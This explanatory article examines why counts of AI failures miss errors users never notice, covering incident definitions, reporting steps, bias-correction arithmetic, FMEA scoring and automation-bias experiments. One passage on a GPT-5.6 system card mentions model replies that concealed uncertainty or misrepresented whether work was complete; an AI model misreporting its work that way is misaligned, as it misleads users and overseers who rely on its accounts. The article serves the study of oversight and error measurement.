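# Detection bias in counts of AI failures and harm

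## How an AI failure becomes a counted harm

Detection bias in counts of AI failures is the distortion that arises when people notice or record some kinds of failure more often than others. AI companies, regulators and researchers judge the systems in use partly by counting complaints, thumbs-down ratings, conversations that users flag, and entries in public incident databases. Each of these counts depends on someone realising that something went wrong, so a wrong answer that convinces everyone who reads it is not counted.

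In a hypothetical case, a tenant in a dispute with a landlord asks a chatbot to put a clause of the lease into plain language. The reply breaks down halfway into repeated fragments, so the tenant clicks the thumbs-down button and types a complaint. The tenant then asks how long the law allows for contesting a rent increase. The chatbot replies clearly that the limit is thirty days and cites a statute, but the real limit is fourteen. The tenant thanks the chatbot and marks the thirtieth day on a calendar. The company's records now contain one complaint, about the garbled reply, which wasted a minute of the tenant's time. The wrong deadline will cause the tenant to lose the right to object, but the records show that exchange as apparently satisfactory.

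Real chat logs contain many exchanges like the one about the deadline. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call this pattern "the confidence trap." The chatbot gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, so the failure looks very much like a success.

### Failure, harm and incident

A failure is an AI output or action that is wrong or harmful by a stated standard, whether or not anyone realises it. For the tenant's deadline, the standard is the statute, which leaves little room for dispute. For a chatbot that praises a hopeless business plan, an assessor has to decide beforehand whether to judge factual accuracy or the user's interests, and that choice will change the number of failures counted.

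Harm is damage to a person, a group, an institution, property or the environment. *Adding structure to AI Harm*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, includes injury to physical health, financial loss and violations of privacy among its categories. A failure can occur without causing harm. If the tenant had never meant to contest the increase, the false deadline would still have been a failure, but it would have hurt nobody.

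AI systems can also cause harm without malfunctioning. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six mechanisms of harm, based on a close study of more than 200 recorded incidents and then checked against a random sample of 200. Only one of the six covers errors, malfunctions and bias in the AI system. The others include deliberate misuse, breakdowns of human oversight, and systems that hurt people by doing what their makers intended, such as apps for producing sexual images of people without their consent. A fall in the number of errors would therefore not show that harm is falling, even if every error were counted.

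"Incident" has two widely used definitions, and they differ on whether anyone has to know. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published one in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of four kinds:

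- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, with financial loss included under property.

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard", and near misses belong there.

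The AI Incident Database, a public collection that a nonprofit group launched in 2020, uses a different definition. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". This definition includes near misses. More importantly, it requires somebody to allege the event before it counts, whereas under the OECD's wording the tenant's loss is an incident once it happens, whether or not anyone knows of it.

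McGregor and colleagues also define an "issue" as an alleged harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". This puts harms that have happened but gone undetected in the same class as harms that have not happened. The grouping is sensible for editors who work from documents, because they cannot tell the two apart, but the difference matters greatly to anyone who wants to know how much damage AI does.

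In practice, the OECD's count also depends on someone noticing an incident, because its monitor draws incidents from news articles. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of incidents worldwide.

### Four steps from event to statistic

An AI failure appears in a statistic only if someone notices it, someone reports it, and someone records it and attributes it to AI.

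*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes a similar process, by which an injury that nobody has perceived becomes a legal dispute. The injured person recognises the injury ("naming"), holds someone responsible ("blaming") and asks for a remedy ("claiming"). The injury becomes a dispute when that request is refused. Only a small fraction of injuries get that far, and most of the rest drop out at the early stages, which court statistics do not cover.

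*The failure occurs.* A case can go uncounted even at this stage, because the harm may involve no identifiable event. A student who relies on a chatbot for a year may learn less without ever receiving a wrong answer. Hoffmann lists AI overreliance's effect on education and AI companions' effect on human relationships among the harms that rarely appear as individual incidents, and excludes them from the analysis.

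*Someone notices.* The tenant's case reaches this step because the chatbot gave a definite wrong answer, but it stops here. Nothing in the reply shows that it is wrong. The first sign comes from outside the conversation, on the twentieth day, when a clerk rejects the objection as late. Even then, the clerk doesn't see that a chatbot was involved, and the tenant may blame a misreading. Felstiner and colleagues describe shipyard workers who assumed they would have trouble breathing after ten years of installing insulation. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a basis for compensation, only when the workers stopped assuming this. The researchers suggested that the level of disputing in a society may depend more on this first perception of harm than on any later decision.

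*Someone reports.* Suppose the tenant reopens the old conversation and finds the error. Telling the company would be easy enough, but complaining won't bring the deadline back, the mistake is embarrassing, and the company asked for a rating three weeks ago, when the answer still looked good. So the tenant tells only a friend. Felstiner and colleagues list this among the ways grievances drop out: people tell those close to them but never the party they hold responsible.

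*Someone records the case and attributes it to AI.* The tenant might instead complain to the housing office, where a clerk files the matter under late submissions, on a form with no field for the cause. Attributing harm to AI is hard even for people who are trying to do it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Perhaps this tenant often misses deadlines and would have missed this one anyway. The test is reasonable, but applying it takes evidence, such as a saved conversation, and people who believe an error have no reason to save the conversation. Public databases have other limits, most of which follow from their reliance on the press.

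A recorded case may not add to the total. Some models produce thousands of unreported incidents, and editors cannot process each by hand. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an incident with the same system and causes as a known one and similar harm. They proposed grouping variants under the first such incident. A hundred tenants given the same false deadline could then appear as one numbered incident with variants beneath it, and a reader who counts only numbered incidents would count them once.

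### Unnoticed and unreported failures

A failure is noticed if the user, or someone else in a position to object, recognises it as a failure, and unnoticed if nobody in that position does. It is unreported if someone noticed it but it never reached the count in question, either because nobody passed it on or because nobody wrote it down. For example, when an AI system gives a tenant the wrong deadline, the failure is unnoticed if the tenant never learns the true one, and unreported if the tenant learns it but tells only a friend. The company's log is missing the failure in both cases.

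Whether a failure is "unreported" depends on "the count in question". A failure that a user marks with a thumbs-down is reported to the developer but not to any public database. The people "in a position to object" are those who meet the output in the ordinary course of its use, such as the user, a colleague or the recipient of a document. If a researcher grading old transcripts finds a mistake that none of these people noticed, it is still an unnoticed failure.

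Unreported and unnoticed failures need different remedies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses mandatory reporting thresholds, voluntary channels, the reporting of near misses and clearer legal frameworks. These can all recover unreported failures, but only if somebody knows there is something to report. A tenant who trusts the thirty-day answer will not file a report, however well designed the form is. To find unnoticed failures, someone has to look where nobody has complained and check the outputs against ground truth, meaning the correct answer or outcome, established independently of the user's reaction.

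Better reporting on its own can make a count less representative. If a company moves its complaint button to a better place and users report twice as many of the errors they notice, the log will show twice as many garbled replies but still no false deadlines, because users don't notice those. Felstiner and colleagues raised a similar objection to the legal reforms of their day. Small claims courts and waived fees help people who already know they have a claim, so they may widen the gap between those people and people who never recognised an injury.

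Published figures often combine failures that users did not notice with failures they noticed but did not mention. Potts and Sudhof had a language model classify 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model found some failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt indication of a problem. Potts and Sudhof call these failures invisible. The most frequent pattern they found was "the walkaway", in which the user ends the conversation abruptly and without explanation. That user may have believed the answer, or may have recognized the problem and gone elsewhere. The 79% therefore includes both kinds of failure, in proportions that transcripts alone do not show.

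### Which measures depend on noticing

The common measures of AI failure differ in whether somebody has to notice a failure before it can be counted. The table shows how each measure treats the tenant's false deadline.

| Measure | How a failure enters it | Does the false deadline enter? |
|---|---|---|
| *Depends on noticing* | | |
| Complaints | A user objects | Only if the tenant learns the real limit and writes in |
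| Ratings | A user clicks, usually just after reading | No; it may even earn a thumbs-up |
| Flagged conversations | A user marks the exchange, or software picks up signs of displeasure | No; the tenant said thank you |
| Incident reports | Someone alleges harm and links it to AI | Only if the story reaches a reporter or an editor |
| *Does not depend on noticing* | | |
| Benchmarks with known answers | Graders compare outputs with an answer key | Yes, if the key covers this rule |
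| Random audits | Reviewers check a random sample of exchanges | Yes, if the sample includes it and the reviewers look up the statute |
| Controlled trials | Researchers give the AI to some people at random and compare outcomes | Yes, as extra missed deadlines in the group with the AI |

The conditions in the last three rows limit what each method can show. An audit doesn't depend on the user noticing an error, but the auditor can miss it too. A reviewer who finds the thirty-day answer plausible has repeated the tenant's mistake. A benchmark measures the error rate on its own questions, not who relied on the answers. A trial can detect harm that nobody has traced to a particular reply, but only in outcomes the researchers thought to measure.

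A measure that doesn't depend on complaints can still miss failures. Potts and Sudhof observe that product teams generally monitor completion rates and response times alongside user satisfaction. Software can log completion and response time without anyone noticing a problem, but it will log the false deadline as a prompt, complete answer. The benchmark, the audit and the trial all rely on a source of truth outside the conversation.

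A survey of users falls between the two groups. It would find errors that people noticed but didn't report to the company, but not the ones they still believe.

Other fields faced this distortion long before AI. Epidemiologists call it ascertainment bias when a sick person's chance of entering the data depends on something besides the illness, such as how often people in a district see a doctor. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population exposed to radiation in which 30 percent develop cancer and only 10 percent know that they are sick. If people with more schooling are more likely to know, a count of known cases will make schooling look like a risk factor for cancer. Criminologists face a gap between the crimes people suffer and the crimes police hear about, which the US government measures by interviewing a large sample of households. The interviews cannot cover homicide, because they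 rely on victims' answers, and the results depend on how the questions are worded. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) put violent crime in 2024 at 28.7 victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older using a redesigned questionnaire, compared with 23.3 using the old one. The interviews still show that police hear about some crimes far more often than others. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that police heard about 75% of motor vehicle thefts that year and about 25% of other household thefts. The survey estimates imply nearly thirteen of those other thefts for every motor vehicle theft, but only a little over four among the thefts that police heard about.

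## How uneven detection distorts totals, comparisons and trends

As with thefts that police never hear about, each step between an AI failure and the statistic passes on only a share of the cases that reach it. The expected count is therefore a product, summed over the kinds of failure:

$$\text{expected count} = \sum_k F_k \, d_k \, r_k \, c_k$$

Here $k$ is a kind of failure, such as garbled replies or wrong legal deadlines, and $F_k$ is the number of failures of that kind in the period. The detection rate $d_k$ is the share of these failures that somebody notices. The reporting rate $r_k$ is the share of noticed failures that someone reports to the record-keeper, and the recording rate $c_k$ is the share of those reports that the record-keeper writes down and attributes to AI. The formula leaves out false alarms, such as complaints about correct answers, which inflate counts in practice.

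If users notice half of the failures of a given kind and report one in twenty of those, and the company correctly logs four in five reports, then 100 failures produce 2 log entries. A reader can't tell from that count alone how many failures were lost at each step. A later rise to 4 entries could mean that failures doubled, or only that the complaint button became easier to use.

If the product of the three rates is the same for every kind of failure and every system, the total is too small, but rankings and percentage changes are right. A company that detects 2% of every kind of failure in each of its models can still tell which model fails more often, provided the counts are large enough to rule out chance. Even if the rates vary by kind of failure, a comparison between two systems is still right if both make the same mixture of failures. Comparisons become unreliable when the mixture changes,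 or when people spot the same kind of failure more readily in one system than in another.

### A model that seems to improve

Suppose a company replaces model A with model B, and each gives 100,000 answers. Users report every error they notice, and the company records every report. Some errors are plain, meaning something in the answer reveals them, and users notice half of these. The rest are confident errors, which are wrong answers given with no sign of doubt, and users notice a tenth of them.

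| Per 100,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 4,000 | 1,500 |
| of which noticed (half) | 2,000 | 750 |
| Confident errors | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| of which noticed (a tenth) | 100 | 400 |
| **All errors** | **5,000** | **5,500** |
| **Noticed errors** | **2,100** | **1,150** |
| **Unnoticed errors** | **2,900** | **4,350** |

Total errors rise by 10% and unnoticed errors by 50%, but noticed errors fall by 45%. Someone reading only the complaint log would conclude the new model is much better.

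A smaller gap in detection would also cause the reversal. Switching to model B removes 2,500 plain errors and adds 3,000 confident ones, so the count of noticed errors falls whenever users notice confident errors at less than five sixths of the rate for plain ones. If users notice 50% of plain errors, the count falls when they notice less than about 42% of confident ones.

### What an unnoticed error costs

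Counting errors gives them all equal weight. Suppose a noticed error does 1 unit of harm, roughly the trouble of rejecting a bad answer and asking again, and an unnoticed one does 5, because the user goes on to act on it. Model A then does 2,100 + (5 × 2,900) = 16,600 units of harm, and model B does 1,150 + (5 × 4,350) = 22,900. Harm is therefore 38% higher with model B, even though complaints are lower by almost half.

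The figure of 5 is an assumption, and a contestable one. Many unnoticed errors are trivial, such as a wrong birth year in an answer that the user forgets within the hour. Others come to light after the count has closed but before anyone relies on them, perhaps because a colleague checks the figures. Let an unnoticed error cost $w$ times as much as a noticed one, on average. The two models do equal harm when

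$$2{,}100 + 2{,}900w = 1{,}150 + 4{,}350w,$$

which gives $w = 950/1{,}450$, or about 0.66. Model B is the more harmful one as long as an unnoticed error costs, on average, more than about two thirds as much as a noticed one.

That threshold is low, but a large share of trivial errors could bring the average below it. If 60% of unnoticed errors cost nothing, 30% are discovered later and cost 1, and 10% cost 5, the average is 0.8 and model B is still worse, though only by about 5%. If instead 65% cost nothing, 30% cost 1 and 5% cost 5, the average is 0.55, and ranking the two models by logged complaints gives the correct order.

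Using one average for all unnoticed errors also hides a difference between the models, since most of B's unnoticed errors are confident and most of A's are plain. If each unnoticed plain error causes 5 units of harm, model B does more harm than A only if each unnoticed confident error causes more than about 2.7 units. That seems likely for legal or medical advice, where people act on what they believe, and much less certain for casual questions.

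### Changes in users, products and record-keeping

Detection rates differ between groups of users as well as between kinds of error. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models rate about 21,000 ChatGPT conversations for failures and for the user's skill with AI. The models found at least one failure in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least skilled users'. Skilled users bring harder tasks and push back more. Among failures in the most skilled users' conversations, 59% were visible, meaning that the user noticed and reacted to them, compared with 12% for the least skilled. These visibility figures exclude conversations in which the user caught some problems and missed others.

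Those percentages imply roughly 380 conversations with visible failures per 1,000 among the most skilled users and 29 per 1,000 among the least skilled. The rate of visible failures is therefore about thirteen times as high for the most skilled users, while the rate of all failures that the raters found is less than three times as high. Even the smaller gap may be overstated, because a user's objection probably also helps a language model detect the failure in the transcript.

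A change in who uses a service can therefore lower its detection rate even if the model stays the same. In the same sample, which runs from May 2023 to July 2025, the share of conversations with the least skilled users rose. Potts and Sudhof found that failures were also less likely to be visible on more complex tasks, after allowing for skill and conversation length. If people bring harder work to AI as it improves, complaints will capture a shrinking share of failures.

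AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, may lower detection further. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that work done in the background gives users fewer chances to see what is happening. If a company moved its customers from chat to agents, complaints per task could fall simply because customers saw less of the work.

Better record-keeping can make failures look more common. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, explains that recorded rates can rise artificially when hospitals get better at finding cases, for example by following patients after discharge. A hospital that checks carefully can therefore appear to have more infections than one that doesn't. The review cites a study in which infection rates were higher where audits were better.

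Some medical researchers therefore distrust very low counts. *Elective cholecystectomy benchmarks*, a study of gallbladder operations, used the best-performing hospitals to set a standard for the rest, but excluded any hospital that had recorded no complications. This rule can exclude a small hospital that really had none, but it stops hospitals from qualifying as top performers by failing to record complications. *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* states the principle as "No report does not equal no occurrence" and asks surgeons to record what they monitored and how often nothing went wrong. Public data on AI incidents seldom allow even a count of how often nothing went wrong, because they lack totals for how much people use each system.

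### Tests built from flagged conversations

Detection bias can also affect the tests that developers run before releasing a model. OpenAI checks the factual accuracy of new models on conversations that users of its earlier models flagged as containing errors. Conversations enter this collection roughly in proportion to $F_k d_k r_k$, so it will contain few errors that users seldom notice, except those in conversations flagged for a different error.

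This selection doesn't always favor the new model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than the previous version on flagged conversations, a smaller improvement than the 52.5% drop in hallucinated (made-up) claims on prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine and law.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later family of models, shows a different pattern. On flagged conversations, the largest model repeated the errors users had reported significantly less often than its predecessor, but it made only slightly fewer factual errors overall. Progress on reported errors was thus a poor guide to progress on errors in general, even within the same conversations. Part of the difference may arise because the test uses known failures of an old model, which should give any new model a small edge, as the blogger thezvi remarked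 about an earlier model in *GPT 5.5*. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) warns against treating error rates on this test as rates in everyday use.

The GPT-5.6 document also contains estimates that do not depend on complaints. OpenAI drew past conversations uniformly at random from those of users who allow it to use their data, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results with an automatic grader. By this measure, replies that concealed uncertainty became about 10% less common, and replies that misrepresented whether the work was complete became about 30% less common. Users would probably have reported few of the replies that concealed uncertainty, because such replies can sound confident even when they are wrong. The estimates still depend on the grader, which can also miss failures.

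### Dividing by the detection rate

A company that knows the detection rate for each kind of error can correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate, a method called inverse-probability weighting. A confident error in the example had a one-in-ten chance of being counted, so each counted one represents ten. This gives 2,000/0.5 + 100/0.1 = 5,000 for model A and 750/0.5 + 400/0.1 = 5,500 for model B, which are the true totals. Where reporting and recording are also incomplete, the divisor is the product $d_k r_k c_k$.

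The rates have to come from outside the complaint log, such as from audits of random samples or errors planted on purpose. The company also needs a separate rate for each kind of error. If it measured a single overall rate of 42% on model A and applied it to model B, it would estimate 1,150/0.42, or about 2,700 errors, half the true number. The corrected figures would show the same false 45% improvement as the raw ones.

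The correction is more sensitive to mistakes in the detection rate when that rate is low. If the company assumes a detection rate of 45% for plain errors when the true rate is 50%, it estimates 1,667 plain errors for model B instead of 1,500. The same five-point mistake for confident errors, assuming 5% when the true rate is 10%, doubles the estimate from 4,000 to 8,000.

Chance also matters more when detection is rare. If users noticed one confident error in a thousand, model B's 4,000 would yield 4 noticed errors on average. Counts of 2 or 6 would be unremarkable, but they would give estimates of 2,000 and 6,000. If users noticed one in ten thousand, about two periods in three would have no noticed errors, and the estimate for those periods would be zero. If nobody ever notices a certain kind of error, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate, so the data are equally consistent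 with ten such errors and ten thousand.

If the detection rate is unknown, it may be impossible to tell which model makes more errors. Suppose the company knows what share of plain errors users notice, but knows only that they notice between 2% and 20% of confident ones. If they notice 20%, the complaints imply 4,500 errors for model A and 3,500 for model B, so B made fewer. If they notice 2%, the same complaints imply 9,000 for A and 21,500 for B, so B made more than twice as many.

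### Failure mode and effects analysis

An older engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), includes difficulty of detection in the score used to decide what to fix first. A team maps out a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), the method was well established in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s.

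Versions of this procedure have been applied to AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the whole procedure, matching each way an AI system can fail with its causes, observable signals and the controls that might contain it.

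In principle, this approach should rank confident errors higher, because a failure that people tend to miss gets a high detection score. But the scoring scales weaken this effect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a scale that assigns the worst detection score to any failure with a probability of 0.2 or more of going undetected. In the two-model example, people miss half of the plain errors and nine tenths of the confident ones, so both kinds would get that score.

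The occurrence score can do more damage. Engineers prefer to base it on field data. *A Tool for Ensuring Consistent Occurrence Ranking in FMEAs* (2008) describes how inconsistent the scores become when a part is new and has no such data, and Quality Magazine advises engineers to look at how similar products perform in the field. Field data work well for a part that stops the car when it breaks, but the most readily available field data for a chatbot are complaints, which leave out errors that nobody detected.

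In Model B, for example, if both kinds of error are equally severe and actual quantities replace scores, the priority of each kind is the number of errors multiplied by the share that users miss. With true frequencies, plain errors come to 1,500 × 0.5 = 750 and confident errors to 4,000 × 0.9 = 3,600, so confident errors get nearly five times the priority. With frequencies taken from complaints, plain errors come to 750 × 0.5 = 375 and confident errors to 400 × 0.9 = 360, so plain errors rank first. If $F$ is the true frequency and $d$ is the detection rate, the priority should be $F(1-d)$, but using complaints makes it $Fd(1-d)$. For a given $F$, as $d$ approaches zero, the correct priority approaches its maximum while the complaint-based priority approaches zero.

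A triage method in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) omits the detection score and multiplies severity, probability and exposure for failures that monitoring software has already found. This is a sensible way to sort a reviewer's queue, but failures the software misses never get a score.

Shebl and colleagues found large differences between expert scores of how often failures occur and hospital incident reports. Two teams at English teaching hospitals analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, and the researchers compared their scores with three years of entries in the hospitals' incident database. The teams expected most of the failures to occur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. One failure that a team expected every three or four days was rated "rare" in the database.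 At the team's rate, that failure alone would have occurred about 300 times in three years, but the database held only 22 relevant incidents of all kinds.

Shebl and colleagues treat this mismatch as evidence against the method. But underreporting would produce the same mismatch, and the study had no independent record of what happened on the wards to distinguish the two explanations. Neither team had listed omitted doses as a possible failure, yet they accounted for seven of the 22 incidents in the database.

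The multiplication itself is open to criticism. The scores are ordinal: a severity of 8 ranks above a severity of 4, but nothing makes it twice as bad. Multiplying a real frequency by a real cost gives an expected cost, as in the harm totals above, whereas multiplying ranks gives a number with no such meaning. Shebl and colleagues set out four objections from an earlier critic, Bowles:

- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, so equal gaps between scores do not mean equal gaps in risk.
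- Very different failures can share a number. A score of 60 can arise in 24 ways.
- Small changes have erratic effects. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but one more point of severity raises the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.
- Comparing two products makes little sense without knowing what a point on one scale is worth in points on another.

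The product is still used. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), on radiotherapy, calculates it while acknowledging that its inputs are ordinal scores assigned by experts.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations issued a joint handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with an "action priority" table. As Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)* explains, a team looks up its three scores in the table and reads off one of three priority levels. SAE International (2021) then added the method to its own FMEA standard. The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and last to detection, according to the engineering software company PTC, whereas the product weighted all three equally. The table avoids multiplying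 ranks and makes it harder for low occurrence and detection scores to lower the priority of a severe failure. But it still relies on the occurrence score that the team supplies, and gives it more weight than detection, so a team that bases that score on complaints can still rank confident errors too low.

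## Automation bias and the errors that monitors miss

Detection rates also depend on how closely people check a system's work, and people tend to check less when a machine is already checking. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a lawyer overlooks a dangerous clause that contract-review software left unmarked. They make a commission error when they act on the aid's wrong advice, as when the lawyer deletes a harmless clause because the software marked it as dangerous.

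In both cases the software failed and the lawyer did not notice. The commission error leaves a false statement on the record, so anyone who later learns the truth can complain about it. If the omission error causes the client to lose money under the clause two years later, the client may blame the lawyer or the other party, but there is no false statement for anyone to flag with a thumbs-down.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. For each case it caught, it missed two and raised about seven false alarms. Staff could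 see every false alarm, but a missed case looked like a patient who had fallen ill without warning, and clinicians who see patients one at a time cannot work out how often the software misses cases.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The best-known measurement of both errors comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). *Does automation bias decision-making?* compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students flew eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened a hundred times in all. For half of the students, a computer announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group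 that the computer was not completely reliable but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The computer gave no alert for six of the events. Students with a computer missed 41% of these events, compared with 3% for students without one. The computer also made six recommendations that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed these 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

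Excessive faith in the computer does not explain this. The students relied on it heavily, but they thought, on average, that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

The computer still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. But more than half of their remaining errors (6.4 of 11.3 per student) came from the twelve times the computer failed, either by causing the error or by not announcing the event. A supervisor checking the computer's log of alerts for errors would have found none of the missed events.

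Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they said in a later questionnaire that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. This is a problem for incident reporting because a pilot who remembers confirming evidence will describe a sound decision and leave out the machine's mistake.

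### Complacency and attention

Researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of an automated system, as distinct from a bad decision based on its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained them largely through attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In the flight experiment, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges rarely needed any, so looking at the gauges less often was reasonable as long as the computer caught every problem.

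Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are susceptible, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A second experiment in Skitka's report, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, qualifies the last point. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation or telling students that they must verify. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of a possible six, but had no effect on omission errors, which averaged a little under two out of six across all conditions.

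A likely reason is that a recommendation prompts people to apply what they have learned, but nothing prompts them when the system is silent. If so, this kind of training would increase the share of remaining errors that produce no complaint.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested the same effect by giving doctors advice that the researchers knew was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an early study of AI advice, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggestion for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced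 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Those gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because nobody read the same images unaided. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

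An experiment published in July 2026 isolated omission errors. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms unaided and then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the tool. Readers also made slightly fewer fixations on these images with the tool, at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 unaided.

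The tool's false alarms did no such damage. On healthy images that it wrongly marked, readers correctly dismissed 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. This is the reverse of the flight experiment, in which wrong recommendations did more damage than missing ones. A plausible explanation is that an experienced reader can quickly judge a marked spot but has no cue to where to look when a mark is missing. Whatever the cause, a hospital that judged this tool by how often radiologists disagreed with its marks would be studying its false alarms, which they handled well.

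Language models give advice in a different form, as a written diagnosis with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored the first group's reasoning at 84.9% and the second group's at 73.3%, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of leading diagnoses that were correct was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

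The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation on the doctors who read it. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Consultation was also voluntary, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial does not show that AI training is useless because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had been trained, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

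*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examined mistakes a model made on its own rather than planted ones. Forty-six doctors answered dermatology questions, saw the model's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions the doctor was initially right and the model was wrong, and the doctor kept the correct answer in 65% of them. Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small and the study did not vary the citations experimentally, but the results fit the idea that the errors most likely to survive review are those that look well supported.

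All but the last of these experiments used far higher error rates than a hospital would accept from a working system: 30% of the later suggestions in Dratsch's study, nearly half of the cases in Taib's, and half of the altered set in Qazi's. Sánchez therefore treats the two mammography studies as evidence that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice, not as estimates of how often it misleads them in practice. The true rate could be lower, because doctors may take more care with real patients, or higher, because people find rare errors harder to catch.

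### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Vigilance research began with wartime radar operators. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for an occasional double jump, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Later work showed that rarity, as well as fatigue, makes people miss things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In this pattern, called the prevalence effect, people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and miss more of what is there.

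The next table applies those miss rates to 1,000 images.

| Share of images with a target | Targets | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

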